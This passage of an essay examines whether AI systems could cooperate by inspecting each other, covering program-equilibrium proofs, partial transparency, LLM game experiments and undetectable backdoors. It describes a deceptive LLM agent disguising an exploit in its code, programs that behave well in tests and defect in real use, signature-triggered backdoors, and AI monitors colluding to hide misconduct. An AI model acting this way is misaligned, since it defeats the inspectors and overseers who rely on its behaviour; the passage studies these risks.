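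The theorem assumes that disclosures cannot be false, that every device can examine the others, and that nobody can override a device after submitting it. The parties must also start from the same probabilities about each other's secrets and have a random signal they all trust. A second theorem replaces exact recognition with programs that check whether the others would disclose and cooperate. To avoid checking each other forever, each program has a small probability ε of cooperating without checking. A party could exploit this, but its gain is at most *u*((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), where *u* is the highest payoff in the game. If ε is 1 percent, that is about 2 percent of *u*.

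Such a device would bind the inspecting state not to exploit what it learned, which is the commitment missing from Coe and Vaynman's model. But a state that could bind itself this firmly could also bind itself not to arm, which would leave inspectors much less to look for. Conditional disclosure is more useful for facts that a promise cannot change, such as how strong an army already is.

DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor AI systems currently have these abilities. Showing a rival the program that makes decisions may also reveal secrets stored in it. They suggest keeping the secrets in a separate part of the program or, as Clifton also proposed, letting isolated copies inspect each other. The copies would run in an environment that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything the agreed rules do not allow. Even then, neural networks that different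 developers trained separately might be unable to recognise each other's commitments.

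## Programs that decide by reading each other's code

The second premise of the argument from inspection is that AI systems can show each other how they decide. Game theorists have studied an idealized version of this, in which each party submits a complete computer program, each program reads the other, and both parties must accept the moves the programs make. Nobody can hand over a false copy or change a program afterwards, so the fourth premise holds by assumption. If mutual inspection could not produce cooperation under these conditions, it would be unlikely to do so under others.

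### The program game

In the disarmament agreement from the first section, each side gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets −1. In the program game, A and B each write a program that makes this choice for them. It takes the text of the other side's program as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". The aim is a program equilibrium, in which neither side would gain by submitting a different program.

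Several researchers have described a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), it appears in four works published between 1984 and 2004, the last by Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced the idea of program equilibrium. The program needs access to its own text to make the comparison. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) explains that a programmer can either supply the text directly or write the program so that it reproduces the text itself.

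If both sides submit this program, the texts match and each side gets 2. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets 0 at best. The same is true for B, so neither gains by switching.

In the first section, a spy's report that B would cooperate gave A no reason to cooperate, because B would cooperate whatever A did. Here B's move depends on the program A submits, so A cannot defect and still receive B's cooperation. This works only because the program binds its owner. If A could overrule its program after B's program had read it, A would submit the cooperative program, defect anyway and collect 3.

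The rule's weakness is that the texts must match exactly. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), the researcher being interviewed notes that one extra space in one program would make both defect. So would a harmless change of wording, such as writing "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" in one program and "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate" in the other.

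Owners can avoid this by agreeing on a text beforehand, as negotiators do with a treaty, but this is much harder for large systems that rival developers have built separately. An owner could also list other programs that deserve cooperation. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, object that someone would then have to decide in advance which programs to trust, when the program should work that out itself.

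Looser comparisons are easy to fool. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched the opponent's code for a particular word. As he remembers it, the winning program contained such words and defected anyway.

### Cooperating only on proof

A better program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. Barasz and colleagues studied one that cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, analysed a version with a limited search, which they call DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DUPOC checks every possible proof of up to *k* characters and cooperates if one of them shows that the other program will cooperate. Otherwise it defects.

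A proof here starts from a program's text and reaches a statement about its output through steps a computer can check. If the other program's only instruction is to cooperate, the proof is simple but longer than ten characters, so with *k* = 10 DUPOC would defect. A limit of a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, would be more than enough.

Nobody can exploit DUPOC as long as its proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. DUPOC cooperates only after proving that the other program will cooperate too, and because the system is sound, the other program does. DUPOC's owner therefore never gets −1, and an opponent never gets more than 2. If two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other, neither owner can do better with a different program.

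Both copies cooperate if *k* is large enough. This is not obvious, because each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. That seems to require an endless chain of proofs about proofs, so one would expect both searches to fail. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what the programs would do, and gave them around five minutes to discuss it. About 95 percent predicted that the programs would defect.

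### Why two copies cooperate

The explanation is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. According to the theorem, for any statement X, a proof system that can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true" can also prove X.

Löb showed that a sound system can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X" only when it can also prove X. This is surprising, because one might expect it to be able to prove that sentence for any X. For example, a system that could prove "if there is a proof that 1 = 2, then 1 = 2" could also prove that 1 = 2. A sound system cannot prove that 1 = 2, so it cannot prove even this modest guarantee about itself.

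For two copies of DUPOC, however, the guarantee follows from their code. Let X be "both copies cooperate". If there is a proof of X, each copy will find it and cooperate, which makes X true. The proof system can derive this conditional from the code without first establishing whether a proof of X exists. By Löb's theorem, a proof of X then exists, so both copies find it and cooperate.

Löb's argument avoids the endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. For two copies of DUPOC, the sentence is "if there is a proof of this sentence, both copies will cooperate". Call it L. The argument has five steps:

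1. Suppose there is a proof of L. A computer can check that proof, and the system can turn the check into a proof of the statement "there is a proof of L".
2. L says that if there is a proof of L, both copies will cooperate. Combining L with the statement from step 1, the system can prove that both copies will cooperate.
3. Each copy finds this proof, so both cooperate.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if there is a proof of L, both copies will cooperate. This is exactly what L says, so the steps amount to a proof of L.
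5. Since there is a proof of L, both copies cooperate.

Löb's theorem allows proofs of any length, but DUPOC only searches for proofs of up to *k* characters. Critch had earlier proved a bounded version of the theorem. It applies to statements that depend on *k*, such as "two copies of DUPOC with limit *k* will cooperate". Suppose a proof system can prove that, for every *k* above some threshold, a proof of the statement within *k* characters would make the statement true. Then the system can also prove that the statement is true for every *k* above some other threshold.

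That general proof has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular *k* mainly adds the digits of that number. Even a billion has only ten digits, so once *k* is large enough, the whole proof fits within the limit. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved the result again in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Their proof shows that a large enough *k* exists but does not calculate it.

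The two programs do not have to be identical. Barasz and colleagues give the argument for two programs written by different people. A proof that both will cooperate would make each of them cooperate, so Löb's theorem applies as before. The programs can be in different languages and even use somewhat different proof systems, so an extra space in one of them no longer prevents cooperation.

Searching through every possible text for a proof would take far too long, because the number of texts grows exponentially with length. Critch and colleagues reply that the order of the search does not affect the result. If the program tried the right proof first, it would finish in a fraction of a second. Owners could therefore supply a proof with their programs, and the programs would only have to check it.

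AI systems can already write long proofs of this kind. The Lean code by Duclaux and colleagues has about 159,000 lines, and AI agents wrote most of it in about two months. But the programs the code analyses are only a few lines long. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer warn that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

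### Trusting until there is proof of defection

Critch and colleagues also studied CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which seems friendlier than DUPOC. It defects only if it finds a proof that the other program will defect. If its proof system is sound, it never defects against a program that cooperates. One might expect two copies of CUPOD to cooperate more easily than two copies of DUPOC.

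If *k* is large enough, both copies defect. Let X now be "both copies defect". If there is a proof of X, each copy will find it and defect, which makes X true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so both copies defect. If they couldn't read each other's code, they would find no proof and would cooperate.

Critch and colleagues think human institutions could fall into the same trap. They suggest that before two institutions open their workings to each other, each should adopt a policy of cooperating once it knows the other will. The institutions could then sign a document that contains their inspection records and predicts that both will cooperate. The prediction would come true because both would act on it. But the document would add no enforcement, so it would be only as reliable as the policies, which a new government or board could change.

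Critch and colleagues could not determine what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem by swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere. In their proof system, this swap turns every proof into another proof of the same length. It also turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves. Because DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects, DUPOC must defect and CUPOD must cooperate, which gives CUPOD's owner a payoff of −1.

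Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in the earlier paper about a program that defects if it finds a proof of the sentence "if I cooperate, the other program will defect". Critch and colleagues had set an "easy" exercise whose answer was that this program cooperates with one that always cooperates. It defects against every program once *k* is large enough. In logic, an "if" sentence counts as true whenever its first part is false, so a proof that the program will defect also serves as the proof it is looking for. A proof that it will defect would therefore make it defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

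That program is only a few lines long, and the researchers who designed it still misjudged what it would do. So even when code is short and completely public, the party inspecting it may not be able to understand it, which is a problem for the third premise.

DUPOC has a different drawback for a selfish owner. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates and gets 2, although it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed a program called PrudentBot to fix this. PrudentBot also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects, so it defects against unconditional cooperators. Barasz and colleagues argue that many things that behave like unconditional cooperators, such as a cold virus that doesn't become more dangerous, deserve no cooperation in return.

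Two copies of PrudentBot cooperate when their proofs can be any length. Duclaux and colleagues show that if proof length is limited, whether the copies cooperate depends on an unsolved problem. PrudentBot may need to prove that another program's proof search will fail, and nobody knows how long PrudentBot's proof has to be.

### Simulating the other program

A program could also predict another's move by running that program with its own code as input, and then copy the predicted move. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

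Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a program that cooperates with a small probability ε without looking at the other program. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would act against it and does the same. He compares it to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

Suppose two copies meet and ε is 1 percent. Each copy has a 99 percent chance of starting a simulation, and the simulated program has the same chance of starting another. On average the chain is 100 programs long. Eventually a program in the chain cooperates without running a simulation. The program simulating it copies that move, and so on back to the start, so both copies always cooperate.

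It would not help B to submit a different program. Suppose B's program cooperates with probability *q* against A's. A's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*. With the payoffs used here, B gains 3 if A cooperates and loses 1 if B itself cooperates, so B expects

3[ε + (1 − ε)*q*] − *q* = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*q*.

If ε is less than two thirds, B's average payoff is highest when *q* is 1, where it equals 2. If ε is 1 percent and B always defects, B gets only 0.03 on average and A loses 0.01, so A's program is slightly exploitable.

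This calculation assumes that B's program behaves the same way in a simulation as in the real game. That is true in this model because the program's only input is the text of A's program. A program that could detect a simulation might cooperate there and defect in the real game.

Simulation can work on a program that nobody understands, such as a neural network. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* finds that programs based on simulation cooperate with programs based on proofs, so rivals would not have to choose the same method.

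*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* explains that adding a third party can make the simulations multiply without end. Each program cooperates without simulating anyone with probability ε and otherwise simulates both of the others, so it starts 2(1 − ε) simulations on average. If ε is 1 percent, the number of simulations almost doubles at each level and will probably never stop growing. Raising ε above one half would prevent this, but the programs would then cooperate without checking the others more than half the time.

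The table compares how these programs behave, assuming that *k* is large and ε is 1 percent.

| Program | Against a copy of itself | Against a program that always cooperates | Against a program that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates only if the texts match | Both cooperate | Defects | Defects |
| DUPOC | Both cooperate | Cooperates | Defects |
| CUPOD | Both defect | Cooperates | Defects |
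| Simulates the other program | Both cooperate | Cooperates | Defects 99 percent of the time |

### Many stable outcomes, some of them unfair

Programs that read each other can make many other outcomes stable too. Tennenholtz in 2004, and Adam Kalai and three colleagues in 2010, proved general results of this kind, which game theorists call folk theorems. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) summarises the theorem as showing that programs can support any individually rational outcome, as repeated games can. As in DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem, an outcome is individually rational when each party does at least as well as it could if the others jointly punished it.

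In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side can guarantee itself a payoff of 0 by defecting. Programs can therefore support very unequal deals, as long as neither side's expected payoff is below 0. For example, suppose A and B submit programs that are identical except for each owner's role and a digit from 0 to 9, which the owner picks at random and keeps secret until both have submitted. The programs add the two digits. If the last digit of the sum is between 0 and 5, A defects and B cooperates. Otherwise both cooperate. If either program differs from the agreed text in any other way, the other one defects.

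A expects 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6 from this deal, and B expects 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = 0.2, far less than the 2 it would get from ordinary cooperation. But if B submitted a program that broke the deal, A's program would defect and B would get 0 at best. B also cannot improve its chances by its choice of digit, because A's digit is random. Neither side therefore has a reason to change its program.

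A deal that favoured B in the same way would be just as stable. Mutual defection would be stable too, since a program that always defects is still the best reply to another that always defects. By inspecting the programs, A and B could see which deal each one follows, but this would not help them choose a fair deal. If A insisted on the unequal deal and B on the equal one, their programs would not match, and both would get 0.

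Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that in more complicated games, programs like theirs leave the parties with a bargaining problem and no guidance for solving it. They expect the problem to be harder when three parties have to divide a prize. One side might try to get its preferred deal by committing to it first, a tactic a later section examines.

There is some evidence that competition would favour cooperation over mutual defection. Duclaux and colleagues studied eight programs, including DUPOC and CUPOD, using the payoffs given here. They found three groups of equilibria. In one, both sides always cooperate and get 2 each. In another, they sometimes cooperate and expect 1.5 each. In the third, they always defect and get 0.

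The researchers then simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common. When programs could read each other completely, every population reached full cooperation. Two of the pairings depend on the unsolved problem about failed searches, and when the researchers assumed the opposite answer, about 96 percent of populations still reached full cooperation. But none of the eight programs proposed a deal like the lottery above, so the simulations do not show whether a fair deal would beat an unfair one.

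### Language models that write the programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether large language models could play games of this kind. They first checked how well the models understood code by asking them whether each of 239 existing strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, answering 88 percent correctly with the strategies' names hidden. It still scored 84 percent when the researchers replaced almost every meaningful name in the code with random text.

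Newer models would probably do better. But a mistake in one case out of eight would be a serious weakness in treaty verification, and these programs were much simpler than a neural network.

In the main experiment, agents built on the model Kimi-K2 wrote Python programs to play against each other. Each run had ten stages, and at each stage both agents read the opponent's previous program and wrote a new one. The new programs received each other's code and played a repeated game, such as ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers also used the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a grid. A player earns a point for any coin, but the opponent loses two points if the coin is the opponent's colour.

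The researchers told some agents to maximise their score. They told others to do so as cooperatively as possible without deceiving anyone, and a third group to deceive the opponent where this would help. Agents of every type scored highest against the cooperative ones. The other two types exploited the cooperative agents to a degree the researchers call moderate. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, but did not score much higher than them.

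One deceptive agent noticed that its opponent in the Coin Game followed a predictable rule. It planned a program that would calculate the opponent's next move, and gave instructions to disguise this as a slightly improved version of a simple strategy, using a decoy function and a misleading comment. The finished program contained neither, but uninformative names hid the calculation. A careful reader could still have found it in about 60 lines of code.

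Another simulation let more successful types of agent become more common. Even though agents could read each other's code, cooperation did not reliably win. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over and remain stable. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised their score replaced both other types.

In a separate test, two agents built on DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar programs, without requiring an exact match. Over ten runs of 20 rounds each, the programs cooperated in 85.5 percent of their moves. After rounds in which both cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. But the agents' instructions also suggested cooperating at first and using tit for tat if the code was hard to interpret. Tit for tat can produce long runs of cooperation even when neither program reads the other's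 code.

Repetition may explain much of the cooperation in the main experiment too. The programs relied most on reading the opponent's code in the first stage, then responded mainly to how the opponent had played. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they also became simpler and more like tit for tat. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about a single decision in which one betrayal would be fatal. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier study by Hutter, in which agents that could see each other's workings learned by trial and error but did not settle on cooperation.

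## How much must be visible for cooperation to hold

The programs in the last section could read each other completely, which real rivals are unlikely to allow. A developer might let a competitor send questions to a model but keep the weights secret, or a government might show inspectors only part of a system's code. Cooperation can still hold under partial inspection, because even a moderate risk of being caught can deter cheating.

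In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2016) worked out how large the risk has to be. As in the first section, let *p* be the probability A assigns to B cooperating. Let *v* be the chance that B notices in time and defects too if A decides to defect. A expects 3*p* − 1 from cooperating and 3*p*(1 − *v*) from defecting, so cooperating is better when 3*pv* is greater than 1. If A is certain that B would otherwise cooperate, B has to notice only a little more than one time in three. If A thinks B is as likely to defect as to cooperate, B has to notice more than two times in three. If *p* is one third or less, A has no reason to cooperate even if B is certain to notice.

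Both numbers are A's own estimates. Capraro and Halpern use them to explain why people cooperate with strangers in anonymous experiments. In everyday life others often notice a change of plan, and people bring that expectation into the laboratory, where it is wrong. But if A has found a blind spot, it will estimate *v* as zero, however thorough the inspectors think they are.

### Programs that act on a belief

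Duclaux and colleagues studied partial visibility by giving each program a belief about the other program instead of its code. A belief is a list of the programs it might be facing, with a probability for each. Every program also has a caution level between 0 and 1. It works out which programs on the list it would cooperate with, adds up their probabilities, and cooperates if the total is at least its caution level.

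DUPOC cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will. Suppose it assigns probability 0.5 to facing another copy of DUPOC, 0.35 to a program that always cooperates and 0.15 to one that always defects. It would cooperate with the first two, so the total probability in favor of cooperating is 0.85. DUPOC therefore cooperates if its caution level is 0.8 and defects if it is 0.9. No program can exploit DUPOC when DUPOC reads its full code, but here, at a caution level of 0.8, DUPOC cooperates even if the opponent is the program that always defects, in which case DUPOC's owner gets −1.

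The experiment used the same eight programs as the last section's: DUPOC, CUPOD, two that never change their move, and four that simulate how the opponent treats simpler programs. The researchers partly hid each program's identity with two kinds of signal. A behavioural signal gives more probability to programs whose moves resemble the real opponent's, and a code signal gives more to programs whose code needs fewer edits to match the opponent's.

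The transparency level is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's program that the signal removes. With eight equally likely programs, the uncertainty starts at three bits. At a level of 0.48, about 1.6 bits remain, roughly the same as with three equally likely programs.

Duclaux and colleagues raised the transparency level from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. At each step they calculated the equilibria and reran their population simulations. With behavioural signals and a caution level of 0.8, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency level of 0.47. At 0.48 an equilibrium with full cooperation appears, and every simulated population reaches full cooperation. The other caution levels have similar thresholds.

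| Caution level | Threshold with behavioural signals | Threshold with code signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change is abrupt because a program switches from defecting to cooperating when the total passes its caution level, rather than cooperating slightly more as its information improves.

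Programs with a caution level of 0.5 need very little information. A code signal at 0.07 leaves almost as much uncertainty as seven equally likely programs would. Programs that require certainty need full transparency. Code signals work at lower levels than behavioural signals when caution is low, but need higher levels when caution is 0.8 or 0.9. Two signals can remove the same share of uncertainty but leave different sets of programs indistinguishable, so the share alone does not determine whether cooperation is possible.

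Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of visibility. Below the threshold, populations end up in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges with behavioural signals, where they cycle without settling.

### What the thresholds can tell us about real systems

The 0.48 figure is not an estimate of how much of a real AI system inspectors need to see. Calculating it requires a complete list of the programs the other side might submit, and no inspector of a neural network has one.

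The thresholds also depend on how these eight programs use their information. In the experiment, the real opponent always has the highest probability on the list, so a program that picked the most likely candidate would identify its opponent at any transparency level above 0. None of them does this, so a cleverer program might need much less transparency.

More transparency might not always help. Two of the pairings depend on the unsolved problem about failed proof searches mentioned in the last section. If the answer is the opposite of the one assumed here, full cooperation is still possible at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher caution levels, cooperation also appears in some ranges of low transparency, disappears as transparency rises, and then returns.

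Owners in the experiment can only choose among eight fixed rules, whereas a real rival could invent a new one. The philosopher David Gauthier had argued that people whose intentions are partly visible do best by cooperating with others who will cooperate. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, raised a related objection, suggesting that Gauthier's argument works only for a single newcomer among people who follow simple rules.

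Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that much work remains before their theory applies to large neural networks. They worry more about too much cooperation than too little. If one AI system is assigned to monitor another, the two might cooperate by hiding misconduct from people, so a designer might want to keep them below the threshold.

### Changes that the other side cannot observe

The same paper contains a theorem that does not depend on the eight programs. An undetectable deviation is a change in what a party will do that leaves everything the other side can observe unchanged. The theorem concerns parties that can always make such a change. Whatever program they have submitted and whatever it learns about the other side, they could replace it with one that looks identical from outside and makes any move they choose. If both parties can do this, the stable outcomes are exactly those of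 the game without inspection. (This applies to pure equilibria, in which each party submits one program instead of choosing at random among several.)

Suppose A and B have submitted programs that cooperate with each other, so each gets 2. A then substitutes a program that looks the same but defects. B's program receives the same information, so it still cooperates, and A gets 3. The original pair was therefore not an equilibrium. The same reasoning rules out any outcome that a party could improve on by changing only its own move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection.

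In this game, one party that can deviate undetected is enough to prevent cooperation. If only A can do so, A's program must defect in any pure equilibrium. B can guarantee itself at least 0 by defecting, so it will not submit a program that cooperates and gets −1.

King James's oath of allegiance had this weakness, because a silent exception left the spoken words unchanged.

Duclaux and colleagues' example for AI is black-box testing, where inspectors see only how a program responds to a set of test inputs. The program's owner can change what it does on every other input without anyone noticing. Tests can deter cheating only if the program cannot tell them from the real situation, and some AI models recognise tests.

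Suppose B tests A's program on a million simulated crises, all dated before 1 January, and the real decision comes after that date. A could submit a program that always cooperates, or one that cooperates until 1 January and defects from then on. Both pass every test, so B's program cooperates with either, and A gets 3 instead of 2 by submitting the second. More tests with dates before 1 January would not help B tell the two programs apart.

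Now suppose B disguises the tests better. A's program still recognises the real decision, but it mistakes one test in a hundred for the real one and defects. B refuses to cooperate if it sees even one defection. A now gets 3 from cheating if the program passes every test and 0 if it fails any, so B needs more than a one in three chance of catching it to deter A. If the mistakes are independent, 41 tests are enough, but no number would be enough if the program never mistook a test for the real decision.

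### Cooperating with similar programs

A very crude signal can also support cooperation, as long as it changes when a party becomes less cooperative. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, each program receives only a number that measures how different the two programs are.

In the paper's simplest example, each owner chooses a threshold for their program, which cooperates if the reported difference is no higher than that threshold. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, with a separate error for each program. If both owners choose a threshold of 1, the gap is 0, so the reported difference never exceeds 1 and both programs always cooperate.

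Suppose A cheats a little by lowering its threshold to 0.9. The gap is now 0.1, so A's program cooperates 80 percent of the time and B's 90 percent. A expects 3 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.9, which is less than the 2 it had before. Defecting more often makes A's program look less like B's, so B's program cooperates less, and A loses more from that than it gains by defecting.

Full cooperation is still possible with larger errors, because the owners can raise their thresholds to match. But if errors have no upper limit, full cooperation is impossible, since even two identical programs will sometimes appear too different. If the number carries no information, only the equilibria of the original game remain.

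The number must also be hard to forge. Suppose A can make B's program read a difference of 0 half the time. If A lowers its threshold to 0.9, B's program still cooperates 95 percent of the time. A's expected payoff is then 3 × 0.95 − 0.8 = 2.05, so A does better by cheating.

Seeing less may even make a fair deal easier to reach. A measure of how much two programs differ can be designed to support very unequal deals, which full access to code can also support. But the paper proves that more natural measures favour equality in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. The measure must treat both sides alike, never rate another program as closer than an exact copy, and reveal little about programs that are very different. Then both sides get the same payoff in any equilibrium where neither could do better in another equilibrium without the other doing worse. Roughly, this is because a party getting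 less could often do better by copying the other's program. The result can fail if the parties must also settle who gets the larger share of the gains from cooperation.

Neural networks did not learn this kind of cooperation easily. The researchers trained pairs of networks on a more complicated version of the dilemma, in which full cooperation gave a payoff of −1 and full defection −5. In 26 runs without preliminary training, each network learned the best response to the other, and the pairs generally ended in mutual defection. In another 28 runs, each network first learned to do well against copies of itself and against random networks, and 26 of these pairs reached a partly cooperative equilibrium. The average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.77, a little more than halfway from full defection to full cooperation. The networks had cooperated almost fully after the preliminary training,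 but they cooperated less once they began adapting to each other.

### Language models that are told they are similar

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine large language models a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and told each one, as a percentage, how similar it was to the other player. Six models always defected at 0 percent similarity and always cooperated at 100 percent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at 80 percent similarity, but never at 100 percent.

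Some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same move. With the payoffs used here, that reasoning favours cooperation once the score is above 50 percent. But it gives the other side little protection. In the threshold example, an owner who chose a less cooperative program also changed the reported difference. In this experiment, the researchers set the score before the models chose, so a model could defect undetected, without changing what the other player saw.

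Some models also cooperated because of scores that carried no information. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still responded to a score when the researchers said it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly recognised such scores as noise, but sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 percent.

In another test, models scored how similar they were to each other after seeing each other's answers and reasoning on very difficult exam questions. They gave high scores even though their answers often differed. When they played using these scores, they achieved about 62 percent of the possible gain from cooperating. When Kundu and colleagues instead gave them scores based on how often their answers agreed, they achieved about 2 percent.

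## Reading a neural network's weights and reasoning

The proofs about DUPOC depend on its text stating the rule it follows. The AI systems that rivals would most want to inspect are neural networks, and nobody writes down the rules a network follows. Engineers write a fairly short program that multiplies and adds numbers, and training then gradually adjusts billions of weights until the outputs improve. The third premise of the argument from inspection is that the inspector can understand what it sees, which for a neural network depends on what the inspector can learn from the weights or from the reasoning the model writes out.

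If a government hands over the weights of the system that will manage its side of a treaty, inspectors can run the network on any input and record its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. But a behaviour such as disarming once the other side has disarmed would come from the combined effect of a great many weights, most of which also contribute to unrelated tasks such as translating French, so the inspectors will not find it written as a line they can read.

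The inspectors cannot try every situation either. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 pieces of text, the number of possible 1,000-piece messages is 1 followed by 5,000 zeros. A single proof could cover them all, as the proofs about DUPOC do, but it would have to use some simple structure in the weights. Researchers do not know how to find such a structure in a large language model that would determine how the model will act.

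### What Rice's theorem rules out

People sometimes cite a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 as proof that no AI system can be verified. The theorem concerns properties of a program's behavior rather than its code. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property. "Breaks the treaty in some situation" is such a property.

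The proof uses Alan Turing's earlier result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. A perfect treaty inspector could tell whether any given program would ever break the treaty. For any program X, we could write a new program that runs X and then, if X stops, breaks the treaty. The new program breaks the treaty exactly when X stops, so by judging it the inspector would also determine whether X stops. No procedure can do that for every X, so there is no perfect inspector.

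The theorem rules out a single procedure that works on all programs, but a particular program may still be possible to analyze. An inspector can reject every program it cannot prove safe, as DUPOC does, though it will then reject some safe ones. An owner who wants a program to pass can write it in a way that makes the proof easier. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that the seL4 operating-system kernel, about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires.

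Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to a neural network producing a single answer, because a network of fixed size always stops after a fixed number of steps. Inspectors could in principle check the network by trying every input, but there are far too many. Cryptography provides a better theoretical reason for pessimism.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Suppose a bank hires a company to train a network that approves or refuses loans. The company could plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by slightly altering the application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to introduce two proofs that the bank may be unable to discover the backdoor.

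The first proof covers inspectors who can only send inputs to the network and read its answers. It works for any model and relies on digital signatures, strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The altered network gives its normal answer unless the input carries a valid signature. An inspector would have to forge a signature to find even one input that triggers the altered behavior. If that takes 2¹²⁸ guesses, a common standard of security, an inspector making a trillion guesses a second would need about 10¹⁹ years. Seeing some of the signed inputs would not help the inspector make another.

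A treaty system altered in this way would cooperate in every test but defect when it received an order signed by its owner. This is an undetectable deviation in the sense of the previous section. Like a mental reservation, it would stay hidden however many precise questions an inspector asked. But an inspector who had the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures.

The second proof covers inspectors who have everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to two simple kinds of network whose training starts from random numbers. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed method on the agreed data but replaces the random numbers with specially prepared ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient test can tell the resulting network from an honest one, even if the trainer also hands over those numbers. A test is efficient if its running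 time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

Both proofs assume that certain problems are hard. The first assumes that nobody can forge signatures in a digital signature scheme. The second covers two kinds of network. For one, it assumes that no efficient method solves certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the other, it assumes that nobody can efficiently find a group of mutually connected points planted in a large random web of connections. Nobody has proved these assumptions, and a fast enough algorithm for any of these problems would remove the guarantee that depends on it.

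If the assumptions hold, a rival cannot learn whether such a network has a backdoor by inspecting it. This also hurts an honest owner, whose clean network looks exactly like one with a backdoor. Iraq's officials were in a similar position after they destroyed their weapons without keeping records.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe the second result as a proof of concept, and the networks it covers are far simpler than a language model. Later work has both extended and limited the idea. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that writes a backdoor directly into a language model's weights. It also cites a 2025 result by Christiano and colleagues on backdoors that no defence can remove when the attacker chooses the function.

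Kaneko's own theorem is more encouraging. It covers poisoning attacks in which the attacker slips examples into the training data and the backdoor's secret trigger rule affects training only through those examples' labels. If 1,000 labelled examples are enough to teach the model the rule, a defender who obtains 1,000 similar examples can learn it by running the same training. An attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

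Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's and defender's success rose together. Neither did better than chance when the secret made the rule as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem.

The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which a treaty inspector probably would not have. Kaneko also notes that the theorem concerns working out the backdoor's rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It applies better to outsiders who tamper with someone else's training data than to a rival state, because a state that trains its own system also controls the random numbers and the weights, which the cryptographic constructions use to plant backdoors.

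### Turning internal activity into text

None of this shows that real models contain such backdoors. Inspectors may still learn something from the weights of a model without one, and how much they can learn depends on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks.

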